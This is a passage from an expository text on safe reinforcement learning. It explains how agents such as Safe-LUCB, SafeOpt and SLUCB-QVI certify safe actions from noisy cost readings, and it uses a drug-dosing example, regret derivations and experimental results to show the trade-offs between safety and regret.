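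Experiments on more complicated problems support the same conclusion. Amani and colleagues ran LSVI-UCB without the true costs and with penalty weights from 0.8 to 0.95. Larger weights reduced both violations and reward, but no weight eliminated the violations. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tasks, an agent received 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for slipping into lava. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

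*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. One agent collected rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and received a strong penalty for crashing into it. Over 100 repetitions, an average of 99.2% of its final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 4.5% for an agent whose shield used the true transition probabilities. The penalised agent also earned more reward, 30.35 against 19.86 excluding penalties. The frequent checkpoint rewards had outweighed the crash penalty. The difference was smaller in most of the paper's other environments, so a penalty can work tolerably well, but how well depends on the task and on tuning.

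Reboul and colleagues object to penalties even when a single attempt reveals for certain whether an action is allowed. They attribute the poor results of learning from penalties to the information lost when this certain answer is mixed into a noisy reward.

### Three difficulties of learning the constraint

An agent that must be safe while it learns the costs can choose only from its certified set, the actions that its data have already shown to be safe with high probability. This restriction creates three difficulties that do not arise when the safe-action set is known.

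The best safe action may lie outside the certified set. If slopes up to 1 are still plausible, the agent can certify doses only up to 0.4, although 0.5 is safe. The ordinary regret argument then fails at its second inequality, because the agent can no longer choose a*. Even an agent that knows the benefit of every dose exactly, and so overestimates nothing, loses 0.1 with each patient. In longer episodes, the loss also lowers the value of earlier states, because that value depends on the reward the agent can get later.

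The agent can collect data about safety only from actions that are already certified. Suppose the drug comes as a tablet that nobody can split, so the only doses are 0 and 0.5. The larger dose is safe, but its cost would be 0.5 if the slope were 1, so the agent cannot certify it. The agent learns nothing about the slope from dose 0, so it never moves to the larger dose. If doses in between are possible, it can start at 0.4, learn from the results and work upwards. Amani and colleagues use a similar example with two safe actions whose features have nothing in common, where the agent keeps repeating the one it knows and never discovers that the other is better. Brorholt and colleagues met this problem with shields learned from data. A cautious shield blocks actions with too little data to judge as well as those known to be risky, so it can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would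 have shown a blocked action to be safe.

The permitted set also depends on random data. To estimate the value of an action, the agent averages the estimated values of the states that followed it in the past. Standard error bounds for averages assume that the function being averaged was fixed before the data came in, but here the same noisy history determines which actions are available in those later states. Ordinary optimistic algorithms also compute their values from past data, but those values change gradually with the data. Their proofs can therefore use a manageable list of functions that comes close to every estimate the algorithm could produce. A certified set can change abruptly. Suppose a later state offers only doses 0 and 0.4, and readings from elsewhere lower the highest plausible slope from 1.001 to 0.999. The dose of 0.4 becomes available, and the estimated value of that state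 jumps from 0 to 0.4. Because of such jumps, a proof can no longer assume that a manageable list exists.

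## How a certified set of safe actions is built from noisy measurements

In 2019, Amani and colleagues introduced Safe-LUCB (safe linear upper confidence bound), a complete method for certifying safe actions from noisy measurements in the one-state case. The agent starts with actions already known to be safe and measures their costs. It uses these measurements to estimate a range of plausible costs for every other action, and certifies an action only if the top of its range is within the limit.

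### A safe place to start

In the dosing example, dose 0 is safe but gives the agent no information, so the agent needs a larger dose that is known to be safe before any data come in. Suppose the slope of the toxicity line is known to be at most 2. A dose of x then has toxicity at most 2x, so every dose up to 0.2 is within the limit of 0.4. Safe-LUCB does the same with several unknown parameters. The user supplies a bound on their overall size, and the agent starts with the actions that would be safe for all parameter values within that bound.

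Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, start instead from a known safe action whose cost the agent also knows. Each trial action mixes it with a random one:

trial action = (1 − γ) × known safe action + γ × random action

The weight γ is the safety gap Δ divided by a bound on how steeply the cost can rise. With dose 0 as the known safe action, the gap is 0.4 and the bound is 2, so γ is 0.2 and the trial doses again go up to 0.2. Chaudhary and Kalathil argue that real systems usually have a known safe action, because operators already run a cautious default and have plenty of data on it. But its cost must be strictly below the limit, because if the gap is zero, γ is also zero and the agent can only repeat the default.

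### From cost readings to a certified dose

After each dose xᵢ, the agent records a noisy cost reading yᵢ. It then estimates the slope by regularised least squares:

estimated slope = (x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ) / A, where A = λ + x₁² + … + xₙ²

The small positive constant λ keeps the formula defined before the first reading, at the price of pulling the estimate slightly towards zero. A measures how much the doses so far can reveal about the slope. The confidence set contains all slopes within β/√A of the estimate, where β controls how cautious the agent is. The highest plausible cost of a dose x is therefore its estimated cost plus β times x/√A, and the agent certifies the dose if

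estimated cost of x + β × uncertainty of x ≤ τ, where the uncertainty of x is x/√A

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent gives 25 patients a dose of 0.2, and the estimated slope equals the true value, 0.8. Ignoring λ, A is 25 × 0.2² = 1, and the standard error of the slope is 0.1/√1 = 0.1. With a margin of two standard errors, slopes from 0.6 to 1.0 are plausible. If the slope were 1.0, a dose of 0.4 would just meet the limit, so the agent certifies doses up to 0.4. After 100 patients at the same dose, the standard error is 0.05, the highest plausible slope is 0.9, and the agent certifies doses up to 0.44.

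If the slope were 0.6, the lower end of the range, doses up to 0.67 would be safe. These doses make up the candidate set, the actions that the data have not yet shown to be unsafe. After 25 patients, the agent can treat doses up to 0.4 as safe and doses above 0.67 as unsafe, and the best safe dose lies between the two.

The agent learns faster once it can use larger doses, because a reading at 0.4 adds 0.16 to A, four times as much as a reading at 0.2. If the next 25 patients receive the newly certified dose of 0.4, A rises from 1 to 5 and the largest certified dose rises to 0.45. With doses of 0.2, the same increase in A would take 100 patients.

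When actions have several features, A is a matrix and the uncertainty of an action x is √(xᵀA⁻¹x), which depends on how well the data cover that kind of action. Suppose a treatment combines two drugs, P and Q, with separate unknown slopes, and 100 patients have each taken 0.2 of P and none of Q. If λ is 0.01, the uncertainty is 0.1 for a dose of 0.2 of P, but 2 for the same dose of Q. Chaudhary and Kalathil use the test in this form, with one inequality for each safety constraint, so the agent does not have to check the parameters in the confidence set one by one.

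### A margin that holds at every check

A margin of two standard errors is too small for strict safety. At a single check, there is about a 2% chance that the estimate is more than two standard errors too low, which would lead the agent to certify unsafe doses. The agent checks again after every patient, so the chance of making this error at least once grows. If the trial went on forever, the estimate would certainly be off by more than two standard errors at some point, and the same is true for any other fixed multiple.

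The agent also moves to a larger dose when earlier readings happen to be low, so the doses are not independent of the noise. Textbook confidence regions assume that inputs are fixed in advance, and *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) notes that they can fail when this assumption does not hold.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a bound that deals with both problems. For a single slope of size at most S, and noise of level R, it gives the margin

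β = R × √(2 ln(√(A/λ) / δ)) + √λ × S

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true slope stays within β/√A of the estimate at all times simultaneously. The first term in β accounts for the noise, and the second accounts for the bias towards zero from λ.

The proof resembles an argument about a gambler who starts with a fortune of 1 and bets on the noise in each reading before seeing it. If no bet is favourable on average, the gambler's expected fortune never exceeds 1, so the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues construct such bets so that the fortune would exceed 1/δ as soon as the noise pushed the estimate too far from the truth. The chance that the estimate is ever that far off is therefore at most δ, even if earlier readings influenced the choice of doses.

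The table applies this margin to the dosing example, with R = 0.1, S = 2 and λ = δ = 0.01. Every patient receives a dose of 0.2, and the average reading happens to equal the true mean cost.

| Patients given 0.2 | Standard error of the slope | Largest certified dose, two standard errors | Largest certified dose, margin valid at all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
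| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The always-valid margin grows very slowly, from 5.7 standard errors after 25 patients to 6.5 after 10,000. It makes the agent much slower to certify actions at first. After 100 patients, the agent has certified less than it would have after 25 with the simpler margin. By 10,000 patients, the difference has almost disappeared.

### The two phases of Safe-LUCB

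In the model behind Safe-LUCB, the same unknown parameters determine both reward and safety. The agent knows how the two are related, so it can learn about safety from reward readings alone. Many later papers give the cost its own parameters and its own readings, but the algorithm works in much the same way:

1. For the first T′ rounds, play random actions from the starting region.
2. In every later round, refit the parameters, redraw the confidence set and recompute the certified set. Then play the certified action with the highest optimistic reward.

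As in OptPess-LP, the agent assumes the worst plausible parameters when it checks safety and the best plausible ones when it compares rewards.

Random actions in the first phase ensure that the data cover every direction. An agent that skips this phase may keep repeating actions that look good and learn little about the others. Amani and colleagues simulated a two-feature problem in which 1,054 rounds of exploration were enough to certify the best action. Without exploration, the certified set did not contain the best action even after 50,000 rounds, and regret grew much faster.

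The further the best action's cost is below the limit, the less the agent has to explore. If the cost is below the limit by a known margin m, the length of the first phase is proportional to (log T)/m². Suppose the largest available dose in the dosing example is 0.45. That dose is then the best one, with a mean cost of 0.36. With exact estimates and a margin of two standard errors, the agent can certify it after giving 127 patients a dose of 0.2. If the largest available dose is 0.49, its mean cost is 0.392 and the agent needs 3,752 patients. Once the agent has certified the best action, the usual argument for optimism gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

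If the best action lies exactly on the limit, no finite amount of exploration is sure to certify it. After T′ rounds of exploration, the remaining error is of order 1/√T′, and the agent may lose about that much in every later round. Leaving out constants, the total loss is

T′ + T/√T′

The sum of the two terms is smallest when T′, the number of exploration rounds, is about T^(2/3), which makes both terms of order T^(2/3). In a run of a million rounds, the agent would explore for about 10,000.

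The slower T^(2/3) rate applies to most problems where the limit matters. If the reward is linear and the actions form a convex set, a best safe action strictly inside the limit is also the best action without the limit. The √T result therefore mainly covers cases where the constraint doesn't reduce long-run reward, or where the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. Amani and colleagues left open whether T^(2/3) could be improved when the best safe action is on the limit, and a later argument showed that √T is achievable there.

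The √T result also requires the agent to know m. When m is unknown, a variant proposed by Amani and colleagues computes a lower bound on m while exploring and ends exploration early if the bound is large enough. Averaged over 20 simulated problems with 15 actions each, its regret came close to that of an agent that knew m. They noted that the T^(2/3) rate still holds in the worst case, but gave no separate regret theorem for the variant.

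Chaudhary and Kalathil also prove regret of order T^(2/3) in a setting where the function to optimise may change arbitrarily from round to round. Their agent first explores, then computes the certified set once and keeps it for the rest of the run.

### When the cost is not linear

A Gaussian process replaces the straight line with a family of smooth curves. The user chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the costs of two actions are related, usually based on the distance between the actions. The agent uses the readings to compute an estimated cost and a standard deviation for each action. The standard deviation is small near measured actions and large far from them. The certification test stays the same, with this standard deviation as the uncertainty.

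*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) extended Safe-LUCB in this way and proved the first sublinear regret bounds for the problem. Its benchmark is the best action at least a chosen distance inside the limit. The extension must start with enough varied safe actions. For a linear cost, as many as there are features is enough, but for a common kernel for smooth curves, the required number grows roughly like (log T)^d, where d is the number of features. In simulations with 100 actions, the algorithm did better than its rivals when it started with many safe actions and poorly when it started with few.

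SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, can start from a single safe action. It assumes that cost changes by at most L, the Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance between actions. If the highest plausible cost of a certified action is u and the cost limit is τ, any action within a distance of (τ − u)/L is also safe. The agent expands the certified region outwards from its starting point, measuring where it is most uncertain. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) first expands the certified region, then looks for the best action inside it. These algorithms have guarantees of finding the best action they can reach, but no bounds on regret. If the safe actions form two separate regions, the agent may never reach the one it did not start in.

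The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls SafeOpt's use of confidence bounds the most popular way of identifying safe settings. However, the guarantee depends on a margin that is hard to calculate in practice. A standard choice is

β = B + R × √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here γ measures how much could be learned about the curve from the readings, and B is an upper bound on the cost function's norm, which is larger for curves that vary more sharply relative to the kernel. An engineer may know roughly how fast a temperature can rise, but not this norm. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, which voids the safety guarantee. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications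 for control* (2025), concluded that methods relying on such a bound cannot currently ensure safety in practice, citing experiments where a wrong bound led to significant safety violations.

Fiedler and colleagues proposed certifying actions using only L and a bound on the noise. In the dosing example, suppose L is 2, the noise never exceeds 0.1 and a dose of 0.2 gives a reading of 0.16. The true cost at 0.2 is then at most 0.26, and doses up to 0.27 are safe even if toxicity is not linear. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm, so it estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Murali, Deka and Baumann find L more intuitive than the norm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026).

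Murali and colleagues also address computing time, which for standard Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of readings. They instead use a weighted average of nearby readings, which takes the same time to update however much data the agent has. Nearby actions may have different costs, so the margin includes a term, L times the radius of the neighbourhood, that does not shrink with more data. In tests that included real terrain data from Mars, their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe locations as a Gaussian-process method, with no violations.

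### What strict safety does not cover

The failure probability δ applies to the whole run. If 100 hospitals ran the dosing trial independently with δ = 0.01, on average at most one of them would ever give a dose with a mean cost above the limit. But the theorem does not bound how many unsafe doses a hospital that did might give, or how large they could be.

The guarantee also holds only if the prior knowledge is correct. If the slope were 3 instead of at most 2, the starting dose of 0.2 would have a mean cost of 0.6, and the first patient could receive an overdose. An error about the noise is harder to notice. If its standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 0.1, a margin intended to be two standard errors would be only one. The chance of certifying an unsafe dose at a single check would then rise from about 2% to 16%. More data would not correct this, because the margin would still be half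 as wide as it should be.

The limit applies to the mean cost. At the best safe dose of 0.5, the mean cost equals the limit of 0.4, so about half of all readings are above it. This may be harmless if the noise comes from an inaccurate instrument, because the patient's true toxicity is still 0.4. But if the noise reflects real differences between patients, about half of them suffer more toxicity than the limit allows.

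### Limiting the realised cost

Dragazis and Pacchiano deal with the case of real variation. In their August 2026 model, the realised cost of dose x for a patient is

realised cost = g(x) × (mean sensitivity of the patient + noise)

The agent knows the dose-response curve g, which rises from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at the full dose. The patient's mean sensitivity is a linear function of known features with unknown weights. The agent also knows bounds on the noise, the features and the weights. It doesn't need to be given a safe starting action, because dose 0 is safe and the bounds guarantee that a range of small doses is safe too.

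A dose qualifies as safe if

g(x) × (mean sensitivity + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where κ is the noise level. This keeps the realised cost within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent doesn't know the mean sensitivity, so it uses the highest plausible value from a confidence set, as in Safe-LUCB.

In the dosing example with g(x) = x, a mean sensitivity of 0.8, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bracket is 0.8 + 0.1 × 3.03 = 1.10, so the largest permitted dose is 0.36. A limit on the mean would allow a dose of 0.5, so each patient gives up 0.14 of benefit.

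Regret does not include this loss, because Dragazis and Pacchiano compare the agent with the best policy that obeys the same stricter rule. This regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of patient features, and its constant grows as the limit τ gets smaller. They also extend the result to non-linear rewards and costs.

The agent doesn't need a separate exploration phase because the model assumes that noise scales with g(x). Dividing a cost reading by g(x) gives the patient's sensitivity plus noise of the same size at every dose, so a tiny dose is as informative as a large one. If the measuring instrument adds a fixed amount of noise, as in the original dosing example, readings at small doses are much less informative.

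The limit on realised cost applies to each round separately. With δ = 0.01, the rule would allow an average of up to 100 breaches in 10,000 rounds. Replacing δ with δ/10,000 would keep the probability of any breach across all 10,000 rounds to at most 0.01, but it would lower the largest permitted dose in the example from 0.36 to 0.30.

In simulation, the algorithm breached its limit in 0.02% of rounds, or about two in each run of 10,000. Dragazis and Pacchiano used artificial problems with 5 or 10 features and ten different limits. In the battery experiment, they used a language model to turn the previous five time steps into 2,048 features and measured regret under two temperature limits.

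## How an agent confined to certified actions can still have low regret

The standard argument for low regret fails when an agent may choose only certified actions, because the best safe action may not be certified yet. Safe-LUCB therefore explores at random first, which can raise its regret to order T^(2/3). SLUCB-QVI, which Amani and colleagues proposed in 2021 for problems with several steps, replaces the exploration phase with an unusually large bonus added to the estimated value of uncertain actions. The bonus leads the agent to try certified actions it knows little about, and the readings from those actions let it certify more actions.

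### What the agent knows at the start

SLUCB-QVI is designed for linear MDPs, in which each state-action pair has d features that the agent knows. The mean reward, the mean cost and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features. The agent does not know the weights, which may differ between steps of an episode.

This linear form keeps learning manageable when there are very many states. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. Both are linear in the features, so Q is too. At each step of the episode, the agent therefore has to estimate only d weights for value and d for cost, even if there are infinitely many states.

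The assumption is strong. If an action's features lie halfway between those of two other actions, its cost and next-state probabilities must each be the average of theirs.

In every state, the agent also knows one action whose mean cost is strictly below the limit, and it knows that cost. Amani and colleagues also cover the case where the agent knows the action but must estimate its cost. The safety gap can vary between states and steps. Here Δ is the smallest gap, because the regret bound depends on it.

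Finally, the features of the actions available in each state must form a star-convex set around those of the known safe action. This means that if the agent can take an action, it can also take every action on the straight line between that action and the known safe one. The dosing example meets this condition because an agent that can give a dose of 0.5 can also give any smaller dose.

### One episode of SLUCB-QVI

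Before each episode, the agent updates its estimates. It starts with the last step, h = H, and works backwards to the first:

1. Fit the cost weights for step h to the cost readings from that step in all earlier episodes.
2. Certify every action whose highest plausible cost is at most τ.
3. Fit the value weights for step h. The target for each earlier episode is the reward received at step h plus the estimated value of the state that followed.
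4. Score each certified action by its fitted value plus κβ times its uncertainty, or by H if that is lower. The highest score in a state becomes the estimated value of that state, for use at step h − 1.

The agent then plays the episode. At each step it takes the certified action with the highest score and records the reward, the cost reading and the next state. It needs to compute certified sets only for its current state and the states it has reached before.

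The certification test has the same form as in the one-state case, with β again controlling how cautious the agent is, but it also uses the known safe action's cost. Suppose that action has features (1, 0) and a cost of 0.1. An action with features (0.5, 0.5) then costs 0.05 plus half of an unknown weight, so the agent has to allow for error only in the unknown part. The known safe action has no unknown part, so it passes the test before any data come in, and the agent always has a certified action to choose.

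The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the multiplier κ, because κ appears only in the score, and the agent chooses from the certified set whatever the scores are.

### Why an ordinary bonus is too small

Suppose each patient can receive drug P or drug Q, but not both, and the toxicity limit is again 0.4. The benefit of either drug equals its dose. P has a toxicity slope of 0.8, so its best safe dose is 0.5. Q has a slope of 0.5, so its best safe dose is 0.8. The agent should end up giving Q at a dose of 0.8.

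The agent has used P so often that it knows the drug almost perfectly, but it has few readings for Q. It estimates that the benefit and toxicity of Q each rise with a slope of 1, plus or minus 1. The toxicity slope could be as high as 2, so the agent can certify Q only up to a dose of 0.2.

With an ordinary bonus, the agent assumes the highest plausible benefit slope, which is also 2. A 0.2 dose of Q then scores 0.4, while a 0.5 dose of P scores 0.5. The agent chooses P and learns nothing new about Q, so it makes the same choice for the next patient. SLUCB-QVI fixes β for the whole run, so with an ordinary bonus the agent would keep choosing P. It would lose 0.3 of benefit with every patient, and its regret would grow linearly.

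With the larger bonus, κ is 6 in this example. The 0.2 dose of Q would score 0.2 × (1 + 6 × 1) = 1.4, which the agent lowers to 1, the most any action can earn in one step. It therefore chooses Q. As readings accumulate, the margin of error shrinks and the agent certifies larger doses. Once the estimated toxicity slope is 0.5 with a margin of 0.1, it can certify doses of Q up to 0.67, and a dose of 0.67 already brings more benefit than any safe dose of P.

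The agent must not widen the margin in the safety test in the same way, because that would shrink the certified set. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) introduced the use of a wider margin for reward than for cost in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, which covers one-state problems and appeared a year before SLUCB-QVI. They call it their main algorithmic innovation.

### Deriving the size of the bonus

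A guarantee of low regret requires at least one certified action to score as high as the true value of the best safe action. Amani and colleagues find such an action by starting at the best safe action and moving towards the known safe action until they reach one that the agent is sure to have certified.

Let w be the uncertainty of the best safe action in the safety test. Consider an action that lies a fraction α of the way from the known safe action to the best safe one. Its mean cost is at most (1 − α)c0 + ατ, because the best safe action has mean cost at most τ. Its uncertainty is αw, because uncertainty is proportional to the distance from the known safe action.

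The agent may overestimate the cost of this intermediate action by up to βαw, and the safety test adds another βαw as a margin. The highest plausible cost is therefore at most

(1 − α)c0 + ατ + 2βαw = c0 + α(Δ + 2βw)

This equals the limit τ when

α = Δ / (Δ + 2βw)

With this α, the intermediate action is certified whenever the confidence set contains the true cost weights. When the agent knows the best safe action well, w is small and α is close to 1. The less it knows, the closer the intermediate action is to the known safe one.

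Next comes the reward that the agent gives up. Because value is linear in the features, the intermediate action is worth at least α times as much as the best safe action. No action can be worth more than H, so the loss is at most

(1 − α)H = 2βwH / (Δ + 2βw) = (2H/Δ) × βαw

The last expression is 2H/Δ times an ordinary bonus of βαw. The agent's actual bonus is at least this large, because it covers uncertainty about all the features and the safety test covers only part of them. Pacchiano and colleagues prove this inequality for the one-state case. The agent needs one ordinary bonus to cover errors in the estimated value, and 2H/Δ more to cover the reward given up, so the multiplier is

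κ = 2H/Δ + 1

In the original dosing example, H is 1 and Δ is 0.4, so κ is 6. After 25 patients at a dose of 0.2, the margin on the slope, two standard errors, was 0.2. For the best safe dose, 0.5, βw is then 0.1 and α is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so the agent is sure to have certified a dose of 0.33. It certified 0.4 in the earlier calculation because its estimate happened to be exactly right. The bound on the loss, (1 − α)H, is 0.33. The extra bonus for a dose of 0.33 is 5 × 0.2 × 0.33, which is also 0.33. The real loss is only 0.17, because the best safe dose earns 0.5 and the bound uses H, which is 1.

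With H = 1, κ equals the multiplier that Pacchiano and colleagues used. Their algorithm has regret of order d√T/Δ, up to logarithmic factors, even if the best choice lies exactly on the limit. However, their constraint is weaker than Safe-LUCB's because it limits the expected cost of a random choice. They also describe a 2019 algorithm by Moradipari and colleagues that achieves √T regret while limiting the mean cost of every action, for convex action sets in which doing nothing is safe and has zero cost.

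### What a small safety gap costs

The known safe action matters in this argument despite its low reward. If its cost is close to the limit, mixing it with an uncertain action leaves little room for error. The table assumes ten-step episodes and βw = 0.05.

| Safety gap Δ | Fraction kept, α | Multiplier κ | Episodes needed for the same bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 41 | 1 × |
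| 0.1 | 0.50 | 201 | 24 × |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 2,001 | about 2,400 × |

The last column follows from the regret bound, which is proportional to κ√K. The bound on average regret per episode is therefore proportional to κ/√K, so if κ doubles, keeping this bound constant takes four times as many episodes.

A large κ increases regret because the bonus also applies to actions the agent certified long ago. If one of them earns slightly less than the best safe action, the agent keeps choosing it until its bonus is smaller than the difference in reward. Uncertainty shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of tries, so if the bonus is multiplied by 41, the agent tries the action about 1,700 times as many times before it stops choosing it.

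Roknilamouki and colleagues' version of the algorithm uses a slightly more selective bonus. The extra part, which has the factor 2H/Δ, depends only on uncertainty about the difference between an action and the known safe one. It is zero at the known safe action, whose cost the agent doesn't need to learn. For actions far from the known safe one, the factor is the same.

Pacchiano and colleagues observed the effect of the gap in a small simulation. The agent chose among four options with average rewards from 0.1 to 0.7, and the known safe option had a cost of zero. The researchers lowered the cost limit in stages to 0.2. Regret grew at each stage, but the agent still met the constraint.

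### From the bonus to a regret bound

The enlarged bonus repairs the chain of inequalities that failed when the best safe action was not certified:

value of the best safe action ≤ score of the certified intermediate action ≤ score of the action played

The first inequality holds because of κ, and the second because the agent plays the certified action with the highest score. In longer episodes, the argument starts at the last step and works backwards. If the agent does not underestimate the values at step h + 1, it does not underestimate them at step h either.

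The regret is then at most the total amount by which the agent overestimates the actions it plays. For each action, this is about κβ times the action's uncertainty. An action that the agent tries often soon has little uncertainty left, so the uncertainties of the actions played at one step of the episode add up to only about √(dK) over K episodes. There are H steps, and β is of order dH, up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying these together gives

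κ × dH × H√(dK) = κ√(d³H⁴K) = κ√(d³H³T)

This is the regret bound that Amani and colleagues published, up to logarithmic factors, although Roknilamouki and colleagues later found the proof incomplete.

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, 2019) gives the same bound, without κ, for LSVI-UCB, the unconstrained algorithm on which SLUCB-QVI builds. The abstract of Amani and colleagues' paper therefore describes the result as nearly matching the best unsafe algorithms. That is fair for growth with T, since both bounds grow as √T. But κ is at least 2H + 1, because costs lie between 0 and 1 and the gap cannot exceed 1. It therefore adds a factor of H to the bound, making it at least 21 times as large as the unconstrained one for ten-step episodes.

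### Why the actions must be star-convex

The argument requires an action between the best safe action and the known safe one. Without such an action, the agent may never learn enough, however large its exploration bonus.

This happens in Amani and colleagues' example of two safe actions whose features are at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Repeating the known action gives no information about the second cost weight, so the agent never certifies the better action and its regret is linear. The enlarged bonus can't help because the certified set contains only one action. The printed example has a limit of 2, but costs lie between 0 and 1, so every action would be safe. With a limit of 0.5, the example works as intended.

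Now suppose the agent can also take any action on the line between the two. The known safe action costs 0.1, and the agent knows only that the other costs at most 1. An action 44% of the way along the line costs at most 0.56 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 1 = 0.496, so the agent can certify it immediately. Readings from this action depend on both weights, so the agent starts to learn about the second. If the other action really costs 0.3, the agent will eventually certify the whole line.

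Every convex set is star-convex, but some star-convex sets are not convex. The doses of P and Q form two lines that meet at zero. This set isn't convex, because the agent cannot give a mixture of the two drugs, but it is star-convex around zero.

Such sets also make it easy to compute which action to choose. In general, finding the action with the highest score is hard, because the bonus bends the score upwards away from well-known actions and can create many separate peaks. But on a straight line from the known safe action, the highest score is at one end of the certified part. With N such lines, the agent only needs to compare the known safe action with the furthest certified action on each line. In the example with P and Q, it compares three options.

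Many real choices do not have this structure. A finite list of two or more distinct actions, such as turning left or right, never does. Roknilamouki and colleagues give the example of a car joining traffic at a junction. The car can drive slowly and let the other cars pass, or accelerate hard and merge ahead of them. Both are reasonable, but the accelerations in between would cause a collision.

### Replacing the intermediate action with a random choice

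When no intermediate action exists, the agent can randomize, taking the best safe action with probability α and the known safe one otherwise. The average features of its choice then equal those the intermediate action would have had, so the shrinking argument still works for averages. Amani and colleagues use this in a second algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, which doesn't need star-convexity and has the same κ and published regret bound as the first.

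To make this possible, they change the constraint. The slides for their 2021 talk show the two versions side by side. In SLUCB-QVI, Amani and colleagues require that the action taken in each state has a mean cost of at most τ. In RSLUCB-QVI, they require only that

the sum over actions a of (probability of choosing a in s) × c(s, a) ≤ τ

Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the agent has two actions, with costs of 0 and 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected cost of 0.5, so the policy counts as safe. But over 1,000 steps, the agent would take about 500 actions that cost twice the limit, and none would count as a violation under RSLUCB-QVI.

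The agent may do this before it has learned anything. If it knows that no cost can exceed 1, choosing between the zero-cost action and an unknown one with equal probability always keeps the expected cost within a limit of 0.5. RSLUCB-QVI does not provide strict safety in the sense used so far, although the abstract of the 2021 paper describes both algorithms as having no safety violation.

The guarantee is still stronger than a single limit on cost over the whole episode. It applies in every state separately, so caution in one state can't offset danger in another. If costs can't be negative, it also means that the agent can choose an action that costs m times the limit with probability at most 1/m. With a limit of 0.05, for example, the agent can take an action with a cost of 1 at most 5% of the time.

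Allowing random choices also changes the policy against which regret is measured. In the example with two actions, suppose each action's reward equals its cost. The best policy under strict safety always takes the first action and earns no reward. The best randomised policy earns 0.5 per step, and RSLUCB-QVI's regret is measured against that policy. Pacchiano and colleagues, whose constraint has the same form, say that it is more relaxed than a limit on each action and should allow more reward.

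It also simplifies the computation. For a fixed list of options with a separate estimate for each, Pacchiano and colleagues show that the agent never has to mix more than two. The agent can find the best mixture with a formula instead of a general-purpose solver.

Whether a random choice is an acceptable substitute depends on what the cost represents. Half a tablet might have half the toxicity of a whole one, while a coin toss between a whole tablet and none exposes half the patients to the full toxicity. The difference is less clear when the cost is itself a probability, such as the chance of a crash. An action with a 5% chance of a crash is as dangerous as a coin toss between one with a 10% chance and one with none.

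### The test on artificial problems

Amani and colleagues did 20 runs on artificial problems with d = 5, H = 3 and K = 10,000, and set the limit at 0.5. The extra reward that LSVI-UCB earned when it was given the true costs is the reward lost by having to learn the constraint on these problems.

SLUCB-QVI had no violations, unlike LSVI-UCB with a penalty on cost. But the penalty weights covered only a narrow range, so this comparison can't show what a much heavier penalty would have done.

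SLUCB-QVI did far better in these tests than its theorem guarantees. Leaving out constants and logarithms, √(d³H³T) is about 10,000 for a run of this size. The gap is at most 0.5, when the known safe action has zero cost, so κ is at least 13 and the regret bound is at least 130,000. But no agent can earn more than 30,000 in 10,000 episodes of three steps, so even an agent that always repeated the known safe action would satisfy the bound. The bound falls below the maximum possible reward only after about 190,000 episodes, or later if the constants are large. The simulations are the only evidence of how much reward SLUCB-QVI earns in runs of this length.

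The small number of runs also limits the evidence on safety. The 20 runs contain 600,000 actions, but the actions in a run aren't independent tests, because an early error in the cost estimate can affect many later ones. If one run in ten included an unsafe action, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 runs. The result is consistent with the chosen δ of 0.01, but 20 runs are too few to confirm a failure rate that low. The proof is much stronger evidence for that rate, since these problems meet its assumptions.

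### Frozen Lake

The second experiment used RSLUCB-QVI on Frozen Lake, where the agent tries to reach a goal by moving in one of four directions, so its set of actions is not star-convex. The agent moves in the chosen direction 90% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Amani and colleagues defined the cost of a move as the probability of entering a dangerous square, and set the limit at 0.1.

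With this cost, an agent can obey the constraint at every step and still slip into a dangerous square. Walking with a dangerous square on one side has a cost of 0.05, half the limit. An agent that does this ten times has a 40% chance of slipping in at least once. A lower limit would reduce the risk, but on slippery ice it might leave some states without a safe move.

Amani and colleagues compared the results with those of CISR, a method modelled on human teaching and introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020). Its automatic teacher watches a student learn and moves it back to a safe state when it comes too close to danger. The teacher does not need to know how to reach the goal. It has a fixed set of interventions and learns from earlier students which one to use at each stage of training.

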